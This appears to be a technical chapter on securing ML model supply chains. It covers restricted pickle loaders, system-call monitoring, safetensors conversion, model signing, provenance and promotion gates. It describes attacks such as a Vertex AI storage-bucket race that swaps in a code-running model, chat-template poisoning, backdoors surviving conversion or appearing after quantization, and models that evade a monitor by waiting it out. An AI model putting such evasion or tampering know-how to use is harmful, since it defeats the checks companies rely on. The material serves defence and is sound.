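PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, runs pickle instructions but allows only functions on a short list. Loading stops if the file refers to any other function. This loader has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Unlike a scanner, it doesn't have to recognise an attack in advance.

But the restricted loader's list of allowed functions is too short for many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the forbidden functions came from major libraries.

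Users can add functions to the list, but have to work out for themselves which are safe. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its own models wouldn't load otherwise, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a suitable list for each library. It starts from the source code that defines the library's type of model and works out which other types of object the model may contain, directly or inside other objects. It also finds the functions needed to rebuild them. It then produces one list of things a file may import and another of functions it may call. For most of the libraries tested, a file could import several hundred items but call only 61.

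Source code doesn't show everything a model may contain, because engineers can attach extra information after creating it. PickleBall therefore replaces any import that isn't on the allowed list with an inert placeholder and continues loading the file. It raises an error only if a program later tries to use the placeholder. A model with leftover training notes can still load, as long as nothing uses the notes.

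The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all the malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%), meaning they gave the same results as under ordinary loading. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 harmless ones. It rejected all 95 models from four of the libraries, including Flair. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two models that the restricted loader accepted. PickleBall did worst on YOLOv11, a popular family of image-recognition models. It loaded 15 of 51, mainly because the files used inconsistent names for the same functions.

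PickleBall increased loading time by an average of 2.62%. That comparison used the slower of Python's two pickle interpreters, so the increase relative to the faster one is probably larger. Making the lists took less than 30 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

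An attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's loader but didn't rule one out. PickleBall also works only on pickle files, so it would not have stopped the attack on Keras's JSON format.

### MOAT and the requests a model makes

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, June 2026) describes MOAT, a method that instead opens the model and monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file, contact another machine or start another program. Hidden code usually has to make such requests to do any damage, whatever file format it came in.

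MOAT divides a model's use into three phases: loading, inference (when it produces answers) and training. Each phase has its own list of expected actions. Reading the model file is expected during loading, but connecting to a remote server is not. Each list needs only 4 to 21 entries because models that run on the same library perform much the same actions. The researchers compiled the lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checking each new kind of action by hand. The working version has lists for loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and for inference in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but none for training.

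In one test, MOAT detected all 31 attacks that the researchers built or borrowed, including some based on CVE-2025-1550. It had no rules written for any of those flaws.

The largest test used 77,974 model files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers inspected them and confirmed that all were malicious, so there were no false alarms. They did not inspect the other files in the same way, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. They also excluded about 10,800 files that needed extra software to run, and discarded files larger than 16 gibibytes. MOAT monitored only the loading phase, so it would have missed a malicious model that attacks only during inference.

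To compare MOAT with other defences, the researchers used a slightly corrected version of PickleBall's collection. The table gives MOAT's results under the original definition of a malicious file, and Kellas and colleagues' results for the other defences.

| Defence | What it checks | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Functions, against a list of forbidden ones | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
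| PyTorch's restricted loader | Functions, against one list of permitted ones | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Functions, against a list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
| MOAT | Requests to the operating system | 21 of 80 | 0 of 254 |

MOAT missed 21 of the malicious files, or 26.2%. Digregorio and colleagues argue that these files pose no real threat, since 18 of them only print a message or do something similar and the others fail or never run their code. When they relabelled all 21 as harmless, MOAT made no errors. Their definition of malicious makes sense for detecting damage, but a company deciding whether to admit a file should prefer the original one, because a model file that prints a message can run code.

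Preparing to monitor a model took between 0.13 and 2.3 seconds, and the monitoring added as much as about 3.2 seconds on average, depending on the library and phase. This delay is acceptable for checking a file once, but for a server in continuous use, the researchers recommend a faster way of monitoring system calls.

MOAT has no defence against a model that detects the monitoring and avoids forbidden actions until the monitoring ends. The working version records forbidden actions but doesn't stop them, so the model has to run in a sandbox. Like PickleBall, MOAT doesn't address attacks on the model's answers.

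The Hugging Face test also shows why false alarms matter. If 23 malicious files in 77,974 is typical, a company that checks 10,000 files will receive about three malicious ones. A scanner with DITTO's 0.7% false-alarm rate would flag about 70 harmless files, and one with PickleScan's 28.7% would flag nearly 2,900. The real numbers may be lower, since the benchmark included many files that had caused trouble for scanners before. But a person who sees mostly false alarms may soon start approving files without looking closely.

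### Quarantine and conversion

A company needs a new base model only occasionally, so it can handle each one carefully and combine several defences. Suppose the assistant team wants a model whose author has published the weights only as a pickle file.

The process that fills the company's internal mirror first downloads the repository to a quarantine area that engineers and tuning jobs can't read. It identifies each file by its contents, because the name may not match them, and runs a scanner to reject known attacks. If the author had also supplied safetensors files, the company could take only those and avoid the risk of opening the pickle files.

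The company opens the model file once, in a new virtual machine that has no network connection or credentials and can only read the quarantined file and write to an empty folder. This step doesn't need a GPU, so a lightweight virtual machine is suitable. The machine tries PyTorch's restricted loader first, then PickleBall. If neither can load the model, the company can choose another model or use ordinary pickle and rely on the virtual machine for protection. A monitor such as MOAT records what the model does, and the company rejects the model if it makes an unexpected request.

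To convert the weights, a program on the same machine copies the name, dimensions and values of every matrix into a safetensors file. Hidden code could have interfered with this program, so the company can't yet trust the result. Without running anything from the file, a second, clean machine checks that it is in safetensors format, that the matrices' byte ranges don't overlap or run past the end of the file, and that the names and dimensions suit the type of model.

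Conversion can also go wrong by accident, for instance if the program omits or misnames a matrix, so the company compares the outputs of the original and converted models. Before deleting the first machine, it runs the original model on a few hundred fixed prompts and saves the probabilities for possible next tokens. It should save them as plain numbers, because opening a pickle file of results would bring back the original risk. The clean machine then loads the converted weights with code from a standard library and runs the same prompts.

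With the same software and type of processor, the results should agree apart from small rounding differences. Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall similarly, running each model on one input with and without the protection and comparing the answers. They then used larger datasets for libraries whose models contained placeholders. Agreement is good evidence that the conversion worked, but it doesn't rule out tampering in the original, since hidden code could have altered both the weights and the saved answers.

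The company copies the converted safetensors file to the mirror with the checked configuration and tokenizer, and sets its tuning jobs and production servers to refuse pickle models. It keeps the original file in quarantine or deletes it. Kellas and colleagues note that model authors often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, so somebody might still load it. The company also records the new file's digest so that nobody can replace the file unnoticed between approval and loading.

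If the model needs its author's Python scripts, conversion isn't enough. An engineer can copy the scripts into the company's repository, send them through the per-commit pipeline, and leave `trust_remote_code` off. The author's later changes won't reach the company automatically. If the scripts are too long or obscure to review, the team should choose a different model.

The 200 weekly adapters don't need this treatment, because the team's training program can save them directly in safetensors. Engineers may still use pickle for temporary files inside the sandbox, where any code hidden in a file gets no more access than the engineers already have. The transfer service at the exit should accept only safetensors and check the contents of each file. Otherwise, a job in the sandbox could save a pickle file under a harmless name, and a production server might open it.

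### Bad behaviour in the weights

Conversion preserves the model's weights, and therefore its behavior. A model that generates offers of refunds the company doesn't give will still generate them afterwards. A backdoor in the weights also survives, and the output comparison probably won't reveal it because none of the test prompts contain the trigger. The company can now open the file safely, but it still has to test how the model behaves before releasing an adapter built on it.

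## Hashes, signatures and provenance for model artefacts

The assistant company can now open its base model safely and train adapters in a sandbox. On the way to production, an adapter passes through the transfer service, the model registry and the server's disk, and somebody could replace it at any point. The company needs to verify that the server is loading the file the team tested, and to be able to find out later how the team made it.

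### Four questions about a file

A digest is a short value used to check whether two files contain the same bytes. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. To check an adapter, the server computes its digest again and compares it with the recorded one. The record has to be somewhere an attacker can't write, because anyone who can replace the adapter can also replace a digest stored in the same folder.

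A signature shows who vouched for the file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key, so it is safe to distribute the signature with the file. The server still has to check the signature against the expected signer's public key, because an attacker can make a valid signature with a different key.

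Provenance is a record of how a file was made. For an adapter, it might list the digests of the base model and the example conversations, the version of the training program, the settings, and the machine that ran the job. Anyone with access to an unsigned record can edit it.

Signed provenance is one kind of attestation. Other attestations can cover anything else that somebody checked, such as a test score. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, ends every such claim with "as attested by identity A". The reader first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If the claim later proves false, the reader knows that A made it and can stop trusting A.

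### Signing a model with many files

A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately doesn't show that they belong together. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, someone could combine files from different versions, such as last month's tokenizer and this month's weights, and every signature would still be valid. Packing everything into one signed archive prevents this. But then a small change to the configuration means processing the whole archive again, and a user who needs one file has to download them all.

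The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, instead signs a list of the files. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of its software in April 2025. Signing works as follows:

1. The program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder and writes the file names and digests into a manifest. It can divide very large files and process the parts in parallel.
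2. It puts the manifest into a standard layout for claims about files, called an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the statement and stores statement and signature together in one envelope.
4. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a small separate file. The model's own files don't change.

The signer can use a long-lived private key, but somebody has to guard it for years, and a thief could sign anything with it until the owner noticed. Sigstore, a free public service, avoids this by using each key only briefly. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and the engineer logs in with an existing account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to that account. The program then signs the manifest and discards the private key. An automated job can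 sign in the same way, using its own identity.

Sigstore then records the signature in Rekor, a public log where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them undetected. The certificate will have expired by the time a user checks the model, but the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. If an attacker takes over an engineer's account and signs a malicious model, the company can also find that signature by searching the log for ones it didn't make.

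Before loading the model, the verifier confirms that the certificate names the expected account, that the log contains the signature, and that the signature is valid for the manifest. It then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. Red Hat tested this on a 2-billion-parameter IBM Granite model. Verification succeeded at first, then failed after the tester deleted the configuration file. A verifier can also check only the files it needs, which helps when a site offers the same weights in several formats.

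The assistant team's sandbox has no route to a public service, and the company may not want a public log to show when it releases models. The company can instead use a private key that training jobs and engineers can't read. The transfer service at the sandbox's exit holds this key.

### What the signature has to cover

Many companies sign only part of what they deploy, often just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the unsigned files, such as the template that arranges the company's instructions and the customer's message into the text the model reads. An attacker who can edit the template can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the weights. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. People rarely do this for models on open sites, because they treat templates as something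 users are free to edit.

For the refund adapter, the manifest should list the adapter's weights and configuration, the tokenizer and the template. The signed statement should also include the base model's digest, which OMS allows as extra information. Otherwise, someone could pair the adapter with a different base model and every file in the adapter's folder would still pass the check.

### Who signs and who checks

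Model publishers have made more progress than model users. NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover the time between training and publication. An insider could alter the model in that interval, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication.

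Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried signing models automatically. Authors upload a model as usual, and the site signs it under their Kaggle identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as an experimental prototype. Hugging Face has long let authors sign uploads with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that few did, probably because managing keys is tedious and signing slows the upload.

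A signature protects users only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that companies still had to set up this check by hand on the servers that download models. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines. One add-on can verify a model's files before the server starts, but only for services an administrator selects. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a popular program for serving models on Kubernetes, and its developers were still reviewing the proposal. For now, the assistant company would have to add verification to its own loading program.

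### Pickle in the Middle

A flaw in Google's Vertex AI shows why it matters where the check happens. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42 found the flaw in the Python library that customers use to upload models. The researchers used a language model to search the code for places where outsiders could influence which storage the library used.

When a customer uploads a model, the library copies it to a storage bucket, and a Google service then reads it from there into the model registry. If the customer didn't name a bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project ID, the string "vertex-staging" and the region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it, and created one if none existed.

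No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, so an attacker could create the expected bucket first. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked only if the victim's default bucket didn't exist yet, as in any project new to Vertex AI in that region, and the victim hadn't chosen another bucket.

Hadad's team set up such a bucket and let any logged-in Google Cloud user read from it and add files to it. That allowed both the victim's library and Google's service to use it without errors. They also set up a small program that Google Cloud would start whenever a new file arrived. In their test, the attack ran as follows:

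| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The victim's library uploads a harmless model of 601 bytes |
| 0.80 seconds | The attacker's program detects it |
| 1.43 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
| 2.46 seconds | Google's service reads the malicious file |

The attacker had about two and a half seconds and finished with one second to spare. A person could hardly have done it by hand, but a program could do it reliably.

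The victim saw a normal upload and later deployed the model. The file was in a pickle-based format, which can run code when opened, so the serving container ran the attacker's program as it loaded the model. The program sent the container's credentials to the researchers, who could use them to read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete set of trained weights. They could also list the names of the victim's BigQuery datasets and tables and read Google's internal logs for that project.

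Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random value to the bucket name in version 1.144.0 on 31 March and a check of the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0 on 15 April. The Hacker News reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks, and that Google had fixed a separate flaw involving predictable bucket names in another part of Vertex AI in February.

### Which checks would have caught the swap

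Google's second fix stops the upload from going to a stranger's bucket. A company that wants protection from the next flaw of this kind also needs to check the file itself. Most of the possible checks sound alike, but several would have failed:

| Check | Effect on the swap |
|---|---|
| Victim records the digest before upload, and the server compares it before loading | Catches it |
| Victim signs before upload, and the server accepts only the victim's signature | Catches it |
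| Victim computes the digest from the copy in the bucket | May miss it, depending on the moment |
| Digest stored in the bucket beside the model | Misses it, because the attacker can replace both |
| Registry computes the digest or signs when the file arrives | Misses it, and approves the malicious file |
| Server checks that a signature is valid but not whose it is | Misses it, because the attacker can sign too |

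The successful checks begin before the file leaves the victim's control and end after its last transfer. A registry that signs whatever it receives would have made this attack worse, because the malicious model would have carried a trusted signature. Signing at upload, as in the Kaggle experiment, could have the same weakness if the file can change between leaving the author's computer and signing.

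Safetensors would have stopped the code from running, but the attacker could still have swapped in weights that made the model behave badly. No digest or signature would have kept the original model secret, because the attacker's program downloaded a copy before replacing it.

Kliukovkin explains why a check like Google's Binary Authorization for Borg may not be enough. If a job starts and then downloads a model from ordinary storage, the admission check covers only the model's address, and the file at that address can change before the download. The program that downloads the model is the first that can check its bytes. A company can avoid this problem by packing the model into a container image and referring to the image by its digest, so that the admission check covers exactly what the machine will fetch.

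The server must also refuse to start if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. A setting that only prints a warning gives no protection. The same attacker can still keep the assistant offline by damaging its files, but that is better than serving the attacker's model. Even after a successful check, another program in the same group of containers might alter the file before the server loads it, so the company should make the files read-only and check them as late as it can.

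An attacker could also substitute an older adapter that the company signed, perhaps the one that wrongly promised refunds. That adapter would pass a check of the signer's identity, so the server should also check that the adapter's digest exactly matches the approved one. The approved digest is a single line in the production settings, which engineers can change only through the per-commit pipeline. The company can therefore protect the model in the same way as a line of code, even though nobody can read the model.

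### What hashing and signing cost

Computing the signature takes the same short time whatever the size of the model, because the program signs only the manifest. Almost all the work that grows with size is in reading the files to compute their digests. At 2 gigabytes per second:

- a 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes 140 ÷ 2 = 70 seconds;
- an 88-megabyte adapter takes 0.088 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.04 seconds.

The team's 200 weekly adapters would take about nine seconds in all, so the sandbox can sign every one automatically.

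Many machines would take longer than 70 seconds. Kliukovkin downloaded a 140-gigabyte artefact in 2,220 seconds, and reading it again to compute the digest took another 1,186 seconds, adding 53% to the download time. The test machine's disk could deliver only about 0.13 gigabytes per second. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could work on each piece while waiting for the next. Files that fit in memory are quicker to read again, and the second reading added just 7% for a 14-gigabyte artefact. Kliukovkin didn't measure the time for contacting Sigstore, which doesn't depend on the size of the model.

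Signing large checkpoints can slow training. Suppose a team tunes every weight of a large model and saves a 140-gigabyte checkpoint every half hour. If training stops while a program computes each digest, signing every checkpoint adds about 4% to the running time at 2 gigabytes per second, and 66% at the speed of Kliukovkin's disk. Chaudhuri and colleagues left checkpoint signing off by default in their software because of such delays, and were looking at ways to do the work in parallel. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) mentions a project to move this work to the GPU.

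The team can instead choose which checkpoints to sign. It should sign any that another team will use or that might become a release. On shared machines, it should also sign any it may restart from. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that an attacker could damage a checkpoint, interrupt the run and let the job resume from the damaged copy. The rest can stay unsigned in storage that only the job can write to, until the team deletes them at the end of the run. Signing a checkpoint weeks after saving it is of limited use, because the signature can't reveal changes made before signing.

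Signing all 200 adapters risks confusing proof of origin with approval. A signature from the sandbox should mean only that a particular run produced the file. If production servers accept that signature, they will accept the 199 rejected adapters too. The company needs a separate signing identity for releases, which the transfer service uses only after an adapter has passed its checks. Production servers should accept only signatures from that identity.

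### The SLSA build levels

A signature on its own tells the company little about how the adapter came about. For that it needs provenance that an engineer or a malicious script can't forge. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards for this. Google based it on its own Borg controls, published it in 2021 and later gave it to OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

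| Level | Requirement | Problems it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build platform is hardened | Tampering during the build |

The assistant team could reach L1 by having its training script save a list of its inputs with each adapter, but whoever runs the script can edit that list. At L2, the sandbox's scheduler would write the record and sign it with its own key. An engineer who altered the record or the adapter would invalidate the signature.

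While the job is running, the script might still make the scheduler's record inaccurate, for example by loading extra conversations that the record leaves out. L3 is meant to prevent this kind of interference with the build and its record. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that, at the higher levels, the program that generates the provenance has to run in an environment that whoever started the job doesn't control.

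This is hard for training because ordinary build services offer isolated environments but usually no GPUs. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that somebody has to build reusable training services with both. The record also has to include any changes that engineers make midway through a long run. None of the levels requires an exact repeat, only that the platform faithfully record what went into a run, so random variation between runs is not much of an obstacle.

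Developers must decide how much detail to record about a dataset, a decision they seldom face with code. The provenance could give only the dataset's name, or it could include a digest of every conversation. The digests would let the company check whether one customer's complaint was in the training data, but they make the record much larger. For the assistant team's 5,000 conversations per adapter, they would take up 160 kilobytes, which is small enough to store, but a developer with billions of examples may find them too large.

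The current version of the standard is 1.2. According to SLSA, its main addition is a separate Source track for how engineers produce and approve source code. This track suits the team's shared training program. SLSA is also drafting a Build Environment track, intended to detect tampering with the core components of build machines.

### What it costs to record training

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system from Intel, uses hardware to help record provenance. It runs each stage of training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other software out and can sign a statement of what code is running inside. For every stage, Atlas computes digests of the inputs and outputs and signs them together with a description of the system. Each record also contains the digest of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model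 back to the original data. Atlas stores the records in a log that accepts additions but no changes.

In preliminary tests on tuning two fairly small language models, this slowed training by less than 8%. The time needed to check a model was proportional to its size, and reusing earlier results cut that time by up to half. With an 8% slowdown, the assistant team would finish about 185 adapters a week instead of 200. If the team used the system only when repeating the winning run, the extra work would be less than a tenth of one run.

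The result may not apply to the team's machines, because the Atlas prototype's protected area is in the main processor, while adapter training runs mostly on a GPU. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that hardware support for GPU attestation is still limited. Until it improves, the company can get much of the benefit from a scheduler that signs its own records, as long as it trusts the scheduler's operators.

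### When the served file is not the signed file

Before using a model, engineers often compress it by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization. The compressed file has a different digest, so the original signature no longer applies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether a user could repeat the compression and compare the results to confirm that a compressed model came from the signed original.

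One study examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the work. GGUF has no place to note the compiler and processor settings, and the repository authors hadn't supplied them elsewhere.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that gave more detail than most. With the published information alone, none of the files in the main 4-bit format matched. They added two missing details: the compiler setting that decides whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds, and, for some models, how strongly the author had compressed each matrix. On standard PC processors, seven of eight files matched exactly. Using the same compiler setting throughout gave identical files on all the machines they tested and raised a standard measure of prediction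 error by only 0.06%.

An approximate match isn't a safe substitute for an exact one. In tests, an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without exceeding the normal differences between machines, and a carefully targeted change evaded the statistical test altogether.

Whoever compresses a model could sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest party can also validly sign a backdoored file. The assistant company avoids this problem if it compresses the model itself, on a build system that records the settings and signs the result. It still has to test the compressed version, because an attacker can prepare weights that become harmful only after compression, even when an honest party compresses them.

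### Good signatures on bad models

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that existing software controls "can and should be extended" to AI. Their case is strong where somebody tampers with a model after training. The swap in Pickle in the Middle is an old kind of attack that a long-established kind of check would have caught. A digest works equally well on a program and on a file of weights, and it takes the assistant team almost no effort. Provenance records also help with accidents. If the team learns that version 12 of its refund conversations was mislabelled, it can search the records and list every adapter that used that version.

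But a bad model can have a valid signature, a correct digest and accurate provenance. The adapter that falsely promises refunds would have all three, as would a base model whose publisher had unknowingly trained it on 250 poisoned documents. Google says that signing lets users trust a model only if the training systems are sound, and CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the quality of a model's behaviour to other papers.

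Hashes, signatures and provenance records establish where a model came from as firmly as they do for code, but they give much weaker grounds for believing that it will behave well. A signature doesn't prove that a program is good either, but the program's provenance leads back to source code that a colleague has read and understood. An adapter's provenance leads back to conversations and base weights that nobody can review in the same way.

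If each signed test result is tied to an adapter's digest, nobody can pass off an earlier adapter's score as the current one's. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that evaluators usually work without such safeguards, and they were considering running tests in protected hardware so that others could rely on the scores. A signed report that an adapter answered 500 refund questions correctly would then be good evidence of how it handled those questions, but the company would still have to decide whether they were the right ones to ask.

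## Deciding which tuned models may leave the sandbox

The assistant team has 200 signed adapters and a record of how it made each one, but its product can use only one. The chosen adapter must pass a promotion gate, a set of checks between the sandbox and production that ends in a recorded decision. A program can complete some of the checks in seconds. Behaviour is harder to check, because the company can test an adapter on only a sample of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs the company didn't test.

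### The claims that come with an adapter

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate for any model, adapter or dataset that a company wants to move into a trusted environment, whether for training or for deployment. Each artefact arrives with two sets of signed claims. Training claims describe how the team made the artefact. Release claims describe what it contains and how others can use it safely. For the refund adapter, they might read as follows:

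| Type | Subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data | Version 12 of the refund conversations, with its digest |
| Training | Code | The exact versions of the training program and its configuration |
| Training | Software environment | Package versions and the digest of the container image |
| Training | Settings | Rank, learning rate, batch size and random seed |
| Training | Hardware | Type of GPU and driver version |
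| Training | Run | Start and end times, and digests of the log and the adapter |
| Release | Identity | Name, version, digest and signer |
| Release | Format | Safetensors only, no pickle |
| Release | Bundled code | None |
| Release | Scans | Findings, with the version of each scanner |
| Release | Tests | Results of basic checks, with their digests |
| Release | Permissions | One GPU, read access to one folder, no outside connections |

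In this design, the settings and hardware details appear only as digests, so the company has to keep the readable records as well.

### One adapter at the gate

Suppose adapter 143 wins the week's comparison and an engineer nominates it for release. Under Tan and colleagues' design, the gate does the following:

1. It checks that the claims are complete and that the files are in a permitted format.
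2. It verifies the signatures and the provenance. The company's policy can also require the base model, datasets and training program to be on approved lists.
3. It scans the files and software packages for hidden code.
4. If the company already monitors programs as they run, the gate can use that evidence too, such as an attempt to contact an outside server during loading.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the adapter. It allows adapter 143 if it finds no problems. If the training record includes 50 conversations with no recorded source, the gate quarantines the adapter until the engineer supplies the missing record or retrains without those conversations. If the adapter's digest doesn't match the signed one, the gate blocks it. The gate records every decision in a machine-readable format.

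Tan and colleagues consider a model that a team downloads from a public site. Its files are unsigned and use a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines them and lists possible remedies, such as converting the model to a permitted format. If a trial load in a sandbox then starts unexpected programs, the gate blocks the model.

Missing provenance is more suspicious in one of the team's own adapters than in a public model. Many public models have none, so a company that blocked them all would have little to choose from. The team's sandbox writes a record for every run, so an adapter without one has probably bypassed the sandbox, and the company should refuse it unless someone can explain why the record is missing.

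Tan and colleagues' paper is a proposal, and they had not yet carried out the evaluation it describes. They plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious model files and models with planted backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. They define coverage as the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every artefact would have perfect coverage, so false alarms will matter as much as coverage.

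### What a program can decide

A program can check anything that has a definite answer in the files or records, such as whether adapter 143 is in safetensors format, whether the sandbox signed it, whether its data is on the approved list and whether its test score is above an agreed threshold. It can run the same checks on all 200 adapters, with no exceptions for an engineer in a hurry.

A person has to choose the threshold and judge whether the test questions resemble what customers ask. The new adapter might answer more refund questions correctly than the old one but be ruder to customers who complain, and someone who knows the business has to weigh accuracy against politeness. A person should also decide what happens to quarantined adapters, and whether an adapter approved for customer chat may start to draft emails or pay refunds. That person should not be the engineer who nominated the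 adapter.

A reviewer who sees a page of passed checks may approve the adapter without looking further. Reading the answers is a better use of the reviewer's time than repeating the program's checks. A reviewer could read 120 answers in an hour, at half a minute each, choosing mainly those on which the old and new adapters disagree. The team nominates only one adapter a week, so the company can spare the time.

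### What official guidance recommends

The fullest official advice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) recommend that companies verify the integrity and provenance of every model component they acquire, including adapters, before using it. They also recommend scanning all models for malware and backdoors, and retesting them after any retraining or addition of new data sources. They suggest only that companies consider requiring human approval for security checks that exceed a risk threshold. They don't cover deploying or operating AI systems.

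In March 2026, cyber security agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, issued revised guidance on AI supply chains. The version from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends that a company verify and test each new model version before approving it, and keep a registry of the approved versions. It also warns that a comparison with old test data is worthless if someone has tampered with that data, so the gate should check the digest of its own test set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists performance testing among the main additions to the earlier edition.

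The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on the minimum contents of a "bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components. Each model's entry includes a digest, the producer (which can mean the company that tuned it) and the model it was tuned from. The list is voluntary. It gives companies a common form for release claims but does not set criteria for accepting a model.

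A draft outline from NIST (2026) covers companies that use and tune predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Its candidate controls include analysing the effects of a change, testing in a separate environment, and checking integrity and provenance. NIST plans another volume for generative models like the assistant. In October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft.

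A company that follows all this advice will know which checks to make, but it must still decide how many test questions are enough and how many failures it can accept.

### How many examples a test needs

A test score is an estimate. If adapter 143 answers 94% of a sample of refund questions correctly, its true rate over all such questions may be somewhat higher or lower. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that calculates how large the sample must be, based on the team's condition for accepting a model, the error the team can tolerate, and how reliable the result must be. The team supplies that many test examples, and the system returns a pass or fail for each new model.

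The calculation rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. Suppose a team tests a model on n independent examples, drawn at random from the questions it will face in use. The chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than e is at most

2 × exp(−2ne²).

The 2 in front is there because the measured rate can be too high or too low. If the team wants this chance to be no more than d, it sets the expression equal to d and solves for n:

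exp(−2ne²) = d/2
2ne² = ln(2/d)
n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For an error of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and a failure chance of one in a thousand (d = 0.001), the formula gives ln(2,000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 examples. Halving the error would quadruple the number. If the team could accept an error of five points, about 1,520 examples would be enough.

Testing more models on the same examples makes it more likely that at least one gets a misleading score by chance. If the team chooses 32 models in advance, it can divide the allowed failure probability of 0.001 equally among them, so each gets 0.001/32. Under the formula, the team then needs about 55,000 examples.

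The number rises much faster when engineers revise each model after learning whether the last one passed. The next model they submit now depends on the results so far, and 32 passes or fails can form 2³² different sequences, or about 4.3 billion. Each sequence could lead the engineers to a different model, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. The team must therefore divide the failure chance by 2³²:

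| Models tested | Failure chance allowed for each | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | About 38,000 |
| 32, all fixed in advance | 0.001 ÷ 32 | About 55,000 |
| 32, each revised after a pass or fail | 0.001 ÷ 2³² | About 149,000 |

Renggli and colleagues give slightly lower numbers for the last two rows, 51,868 and 145,443, because they count errors in one direction only.

For the assistant team's 200 adapters, the same formula gives about 64,000 examples if the team fixes all of them in advance and about 731,000 if it revises each one after seeing a result. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 examples a month reasonable, since two to four engineers could label that many in a day at two seconds each. Judging a customer-service answer takes longer. At 30 seconds each, even 38,000 answers would take one person 317 hours.

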